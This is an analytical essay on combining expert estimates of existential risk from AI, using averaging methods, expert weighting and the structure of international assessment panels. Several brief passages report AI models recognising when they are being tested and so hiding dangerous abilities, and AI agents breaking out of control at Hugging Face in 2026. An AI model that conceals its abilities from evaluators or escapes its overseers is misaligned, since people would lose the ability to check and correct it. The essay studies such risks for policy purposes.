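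The outside specialists who have answered are mostly less worried about extinction itself than AI researchers are. Most of IST's respondents put the risk below 1%, which is closer to the superforecasters' 0.38% than to the 3% from AI experts in the same tournament, although IST's question covered 50 years and the tournament's covered the period to 2100. AI Impacts' 5% is less comparable because it also includes disempowerment.

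They are at least as worried about control and government. The people who know public institutions best have little confidence in them, but several of the arguments for low estimates, including Narayanan and Kapoor's, depend on institutions responding to early failures. A reader reassured by IST's answer on extinction should give equal weight to its respondents' doubts about whether anyone would act on a warning.

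| Group | Question | Answer | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 US national security practitioners | AI causes extinction within 50 years | Most said under 1% | IST, with the Future of Life Institute |
| Same | AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33% | Same |
| 362 foreign-policy experts, mostly North American | Extinction | Not asked | CFR, with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation |
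| Same | Domestic institutions keep pace with AI by 2035 | 5% expected this | Same |
| RAND team of three | Could AI kill everyone? | Not with nuclear weapons; disease and potent greenhouse gases not ruled out | RAND |
| 46 biology and biosecurity experts | People cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 | Median 0.3%; 1.5% if AI matches top virologists on a test | Forecasting Research Institute |
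| 65 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists | Similar outbreak in 2028, after the laboratory trial | Median 0.2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Economists and philosophers, as professions | Extinction from AI | No large survey | None |
| Researchers in Africa and Latin America | Extinction from AI | Too few in any survey | None |

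## Combining conflicting judgements

Most of the national security practitioners in the IST survey put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, while the median attendee at the Summit on Existential Security gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a 25% chance. If a reader averages several such figures, the result depends heavily on the kind of average, even when everyone has answered the same question.

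### Three averages of the same five estimates

Suppose five experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.01%, 0.1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 13.0% and the median is 5%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which is 1.4%.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. To pool n estimates, multiply their odds together, take the nth root and turn the result back into a probability:

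pooled odds = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds ÷ (1 + pooled odds)

For the five experts the pooled odds are 0.0142, which gives 1.4%. A newspaper could therefore report their view as one in eight, one in 20 or one in 70. The averages also respond differently when one expert changes their mind or leaves:

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of the odds |
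|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Lowest estimate falls from 0.01% to one in a million | 13.0% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Highest estimate rises from 50% to 90% | 21.0% | 5% | 2.2% |
| The expert who said 50% leaves | 3.8% | 2.6% | 0.5% |

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the mean is right if one of the experts has the correct probability and we have no idea which one. (Averaging log odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.) It also points out that the mean probabilities of separate outcomes add up to the mean probability of their total, which isn't generally true of geometric means. Suppose one person gives extinction 1% and permanent disempowerment 9%, and another gives them 9% and 1%. Both put existential catastrophe at 10%. The means are 5% for each outcome, which add up to 10%, but pooling the odds gives about 3.1% for each, or 6.1%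 in total.

The weakness of the mean is that low estimates hardly affect it. Someone with excellent evidence that the risk is one in a million would move it about as far as someone who vaguely felt it was one in 10,000. The geometric mean of the odds responds to such evidence, and it has a good record on ordinary questions. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared methods on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean of the odds beat both the mean and the median. Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* report similar results from the forecasting site Metaculus.

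Geometric pooling also has a theoretical argument in its favour. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, it gives the same answer a person would reach by treating everyone else's opinion as evidence and updating on it by the rules of probability. When everyone starts from the same prior beliefs, the ordinary mean can't do this except in trivial cases. But people who disagree about AI usually start from very different beliefs, so it is doubtful that this result applies to them.

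The median hardly responds to extreme answers, but in a small or divided group it can jump when one person joins or leaves.

In the 2022 persuasion tournament, estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, leaving out people who answered exactly zero. The combined estimate depended on the method. The geometric mean of the odds was roughly 0.4%, the median about 1% and the mean at least 3%. Seven of the 163 respondents answered zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other answers, so anyone using it has to drop the zeros or replace them with an arbitrary small number.

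Averages can also hide a good chance that the risk is tiny. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and an expert thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. The expert's overall probability is 50% × 50%, or 25%. Yet the risk is below 1% in three of the four possible combinations. Bates makes this kind of argument about out-of-control AGI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates's best estimate of the risk is 1.6%, and the paper puts the true figure as more likely than not below 3%, because "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

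Means mislead anyone who wants to know the typical case. But someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should still use the mean, which is 25% in the two-step example, because the expected loss depends on it. Since most combinations give a low figure, there is reason to find out which combination is correct before spending a great deal. Percentiles describe what experts think better than any average does.

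### Weighting experts by their scores

All three averages count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out a method in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Analysts have used it for nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions, where data are scarce and experts disagree.

The analyst first asks each expert about perhaps ten quantities whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. The expert gives a range for each, for example one that should contain the true value 90% of the time. If only four of an expert's ten ranges contain the true value, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because someone whose ranges were accurate would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tests. Cooke's calibration score is a probability of this kind. Experts also get an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, since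 anyone can be safe by saying that a city has between one and 100 million inhabitants. Then

weight = calibration score × information score

and an expert whose calibration score is below a set limit gets no weight at all.

The weights can matter as much as the kind of average. If the five experts' estimates were weighted 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and zero, from the lowest estimate to the highest, the weighted mean would be 2.0%. Reversing the weights would make it 24.0%.

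The test questions therefore have to measure the right skill, and such questions are hard to find for existential risk. Questions about the next AI benchmark would have favoured the tournament's experts over its superforecasters, while questions about the price of green hydrogen would have favoured the superforecasters. Neither kind tests whether someone can judge how an AI with bad goals would behave or how a government would react to it. Both sides would also often score similarly, because they disagree mainly about the distant future.

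Cooke's method would work better for parts of the problem. Biologists could give ranges for the results of laboratory trials before the trials finish, and security specialists could give ranges for how long companies take to fix newly discovered flaws. Each group's weights would then apply to its estimates for its own part of the problem, not to an overall probability of extinction.

### A hundred people and three opinions

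Equal weights are also wrong when several experts have the same source for their opinion. For equally accurate experts, a simple formula shows how many independent ones a group is worth:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here n is the number of experts and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always make the same mistake. With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred experts are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones. A thousand are also equivalent to 3.3, so inviting more people from the same circle adds almost no information.

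Nobody can measure how correlated forecasters' errors are when they forecast extinction, because nobody knows the errors. The correlation has been high for forecasts of AI progress, since groups with very different backgrounds and opinions all underestimated that progress.

One remedy is to count sources of opinion instead of people. If the experts who said 10% and 50% had learned the case for danger from the same book, an analyst could average their estimates and count the result as one. The group's mean would then fall from 13.0% to 8.8%. If the two lowest estimates came from superforecasters who regularly discuss their forecasts with each other, merging those instead would raise the mean to 16.3%. An analyst can therefore push the result in either direction by looking for shared sources on only one side.

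Independent evidence can justify a conclusion more extreme than anyone's estimate. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both start at 50%, study separate evidence and each arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by three to one, which combines to nine to one, so someone who knows both results should say 10%. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined answer would be 50%. To combine two opinions correctly, we need to know where each person started and what they learned, but surveys almost never collect this information.

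### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor, who also wrote "AI as Normal Technology", argue that governments should not use these probabilities, no matter how they are combined. They describe three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and say that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

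One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the driver's reference class. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

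Another approach is to use a reliable theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how rare large ones are. They can then use physics to calculate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, the main unknowns are technical progress and politics, and neither has an accepted model.

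The remaining option is to trust people with good forecasting records. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a good record on elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, and that scoring rules hardly penalise people who exaggerate rare dangers. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about a hundred million questions under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

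Those numbers depend on a set-up that makes the difference very hard to see. The two forecasters answer different questions, and the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so only one question in a hundred involves a chance below 1%. Suppose instead that both answer the same 300 questions about rare events, and that one says 1% every time while the other says one in a million. If none of the events happens, the first forecaster looks wrong, because

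0.99^300 ≈ 5%

is the chance of no events at all if 1% was right. So a few hundred questions could expose a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They would need to be about unrelated events, though, and doing well on them would still not prove that someone can judge extinction from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on that calculation. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't one. For example, a ban on releasing open AI models would burden companies and researchers who may reasonably reject the forecast behind it. The forecasts also vary too much to support one policy. In the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

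They then list reasons why forecasters may exaggerate the risk, including that worried people are more likely to enter the field. They leave out reasons why forecasters may underestimate it, arguing that people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That principle is defensible for a government deciding whether to restrict something, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high. Most forecasters failed to foresee recent AI progress, which suggests at least one error in the other direction.

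### Policies that work at 0.01% and at 50%

If every policy rests on some guess about the future, as Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ, a short calculation can bring out the guess behind a decision. If money is the only consideration, a measure is worth taking when

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss > cost

Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk. If each of the eight billion lives at stake is valued at $1 million, a deliberately low figure, the measure is worth taking whenever the risk is above one in 80,000. A government that rejects it is acting as if the risk were lower or the measure wouldn't work, even if no official states a probability.

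If a measure with the same effect costs $100 trillion, nearly a year's output of the world economy, it is worth taking only if the probability is above 12.5%. The five experts' mean of 13.0% is above that threshold, but their median of 5% and geometric mean of 1.4% are below it, so whether to spend the $100 trillion depends on which average is used. The $10 billion measure is worth taking even at one expert's estimate of 0.01%.

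Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Reporting AI incidents, repairing software flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA are plausible candidates, since they also protect people against ordinary accidents and crime. This approach avoids a lot of argument about p(doom), but it can't settle whether to stop developing frontier AI, the decision that most divides people with high and low estimates.

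Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asked that policies be helpful on balance if the risk turns out to be high. This is a fair addition, because a policy tested only against a negligible risk isn't sound across the whole range of possible risk levels.

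Another reader raised a problem with putting a p(doom) into a formula like the one above. The chance that an asteroid will strike if nobody tries to deflect it is a clear baseline for deciding whether to try. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. If someone says 2% because they expect strict regulation to succeed, a government can't cite that estimate as a reason not to regulate.

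### The International AI Safety Report

Official panels mostly combine judgements in words. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government commissioned the 2026 edition (IISD, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*), and the UK AI Security Institute provides part of its secretariat.

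Yoshua Bengio chaired the report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and has ultimate responsibility for its text. A team of more than 30 wrote it, with full discretion over the content. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback. The 29 include China but not the United States, where most frontier AI companies are based.

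The contributors held a wide range of views. Kapoor was one of the writers, and the senior advisers included Narayanan, Geoffrey Hinton and Thomas Dietterich. Dietterich had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed a draft. The writers considered reviewers' comments and used them "where appropriate", so no company could veto a passage.

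Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". They conclude that current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously. They also warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which could hide dangerous abilities. Their evidence predates December 2025, so their conclusion about "current" systems doesn't cover the models that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

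Readers can't tell how many contributors agreed with that conclusion. According to the introduction, the contributors differ on some points, but it doesn't list those points or who disagrees. Under a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent any individual's views. The 2024 interim edition was more open about the division. Computer Weekly reported that it included differing opinions on how likely extreme risks such as loss of control were.

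### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly founded its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set the panel's size at 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep doing so.

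The Secretary-General proposes the panel's members and the General Assembly appoints them. The 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The limit on nationality keeps any one country from dominating, but the founding resolution doesn't require a balance between people who worry about extinction and people who don't. It also doesn't bar employees of AI companies, require the panel to publish members' interests, or set out what should happen if a conflict of interest is serious. During the debate on the appointments, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

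The panel is not allowed to assess military AI, which is a large gap for anyone interested in existential risk. It could examine how an AI agent escapes from a company's test, for example, but not what might happen if a similar agent helped run a nuclear force.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI handles disagreement much as Bengio and colleagues do. It describes the content of its *Preliminary Report* (2026) as "a broad consensus among its members" and doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. In September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which doesn't estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control.

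According to the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. It offers two explanations of the break-in. The milder is that people overlooked basic computer security, and the more serious is that current training can give AI agents goals of their own. Presenting both is useful, but knowing how many of the 40 members favour each would be more useful.

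Bengio and colleagues found that current systems couldn't cause a loss of control, and seven months later the UN panel announced that the conditions for one had come together. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the UN panel had the events of the summer to consider and counts as a loss of control any situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system, even if they could regain control later. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, so the two groups are not fully independent, and their agreement should count for more than a single source but less than two independent ones.

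### What the climate panel does differently

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has had decades to develop its rules, and commentators often propose it as a model for AI.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing people | Chair leads the writers; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | Secretary-General proposes members; General Assembly appoints them | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors; an elected bureau of scientists selects them |
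| Balance | Advisers from 29 countries and three international bodies | At most two members per nationality or employer | Bureau aims for a range of views, regions and expertise |
| Conflicts of interest | Contributors' affiliations appear beside their names | Members disclose interests at nomination and afterwards | Authors disclose interests; an unresolved conflict normally disqualifies them |
| Disagreement | General disclaimer | General disclaimer | Differing scientific views belong in the text |
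| Government approval | None | None | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line |

The IPCC's 2011 conflict-of-interest policy distinguishes conflicts of interest from strong opinions. Someone has a conflict if they could gain directly and materially from the assessment's conclusions. The IPCC handles strong opinions by choosing authors with different views. By this standard, an engineer who owns shares in OpenAI has a conflict, while a philosopher who is convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone has only a strong opinion and should sit on a panel with someone equally convinced of the opposite.

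Many people with inside knowledge of frontier models own shares in AI companies, so barring every shareholder would exclude much of that knowledge. A panel could instead let shareholders give evidence and answer questions but not write the conclusions.

Government approval would be a poor rule for an AI panel to copy from the IPCC. Approval makes it hard for governments to disown the findings later, but it also gives each one a chance to weaken sentences it dislikes, and several governments are racing to build the most capable AI. The IPCC's vocabulary for uncertainty would be more useful. IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding by how much evidence there is and how far experts agree, and add a probability only when they can justify one. "Very likely", for instance, means at least 90%. An AI panel could say that the evidence on permanent loss of control is limited and agreement is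 low, which would be more informative than saying nothing and would not require a number that nobody can defend.

### A specification for a balanced assessment

A better assessment could combine a survey with a panel. The survey would show how opinion is distributed, and the panel would examine the reasons behind it.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Invite 400 people at random from each of six lists; pay enough for about half to answer; ask a random sample of those who refuse one short question by phone |
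| Disciplines | AI researchers; technical staff of frontier companies; AI safety specialists; specialists in disease, computer security and war; specialists in government and economics; forecasters |
| Disclosure | Every respondent reports employer, shares and main funders; panel members' reports are public |
| Question variants | Extinction and disempowerment separately; dates of 2050 and 2100; percentages for half of respondents and "1 in X" for the rest; with and without strict regulation |
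| Recorded dissent | Any panel member may publish a signed objection beside the passage it concerns, with the evidence that would change their mind |

Respondents should be able to give a range, or to say that no number would be meaningful and explain why. The organisers would report how many did so. Before sending out the questions, they should watch people from each discipline answer a draft while thinking aloud, as AI Impacts does, because a virologist and an engineer may understand "loss of control" differently.

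The results should appear separately for each discipline, with the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles and the anonymous individual answers, so that anyone can calculate the average they prefer. The panel should include at least two people who consider existential catastrophe from AI very unlikely and two who consider it likely, and none of its authors should hold shares in an AI company.

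With about 200 answers from each list, chance would shift a reported share by up to seven percentage points. That is precise enough to tell whether biologists and AI researchers hold very different views, but not to distinguish 5% of a group from 10%. Paying 1,200 respondents $200 each would cost $240,000. The hardest part would be getting the list of company staff, because the companies would have to supply it and promise not to ask who had answered.
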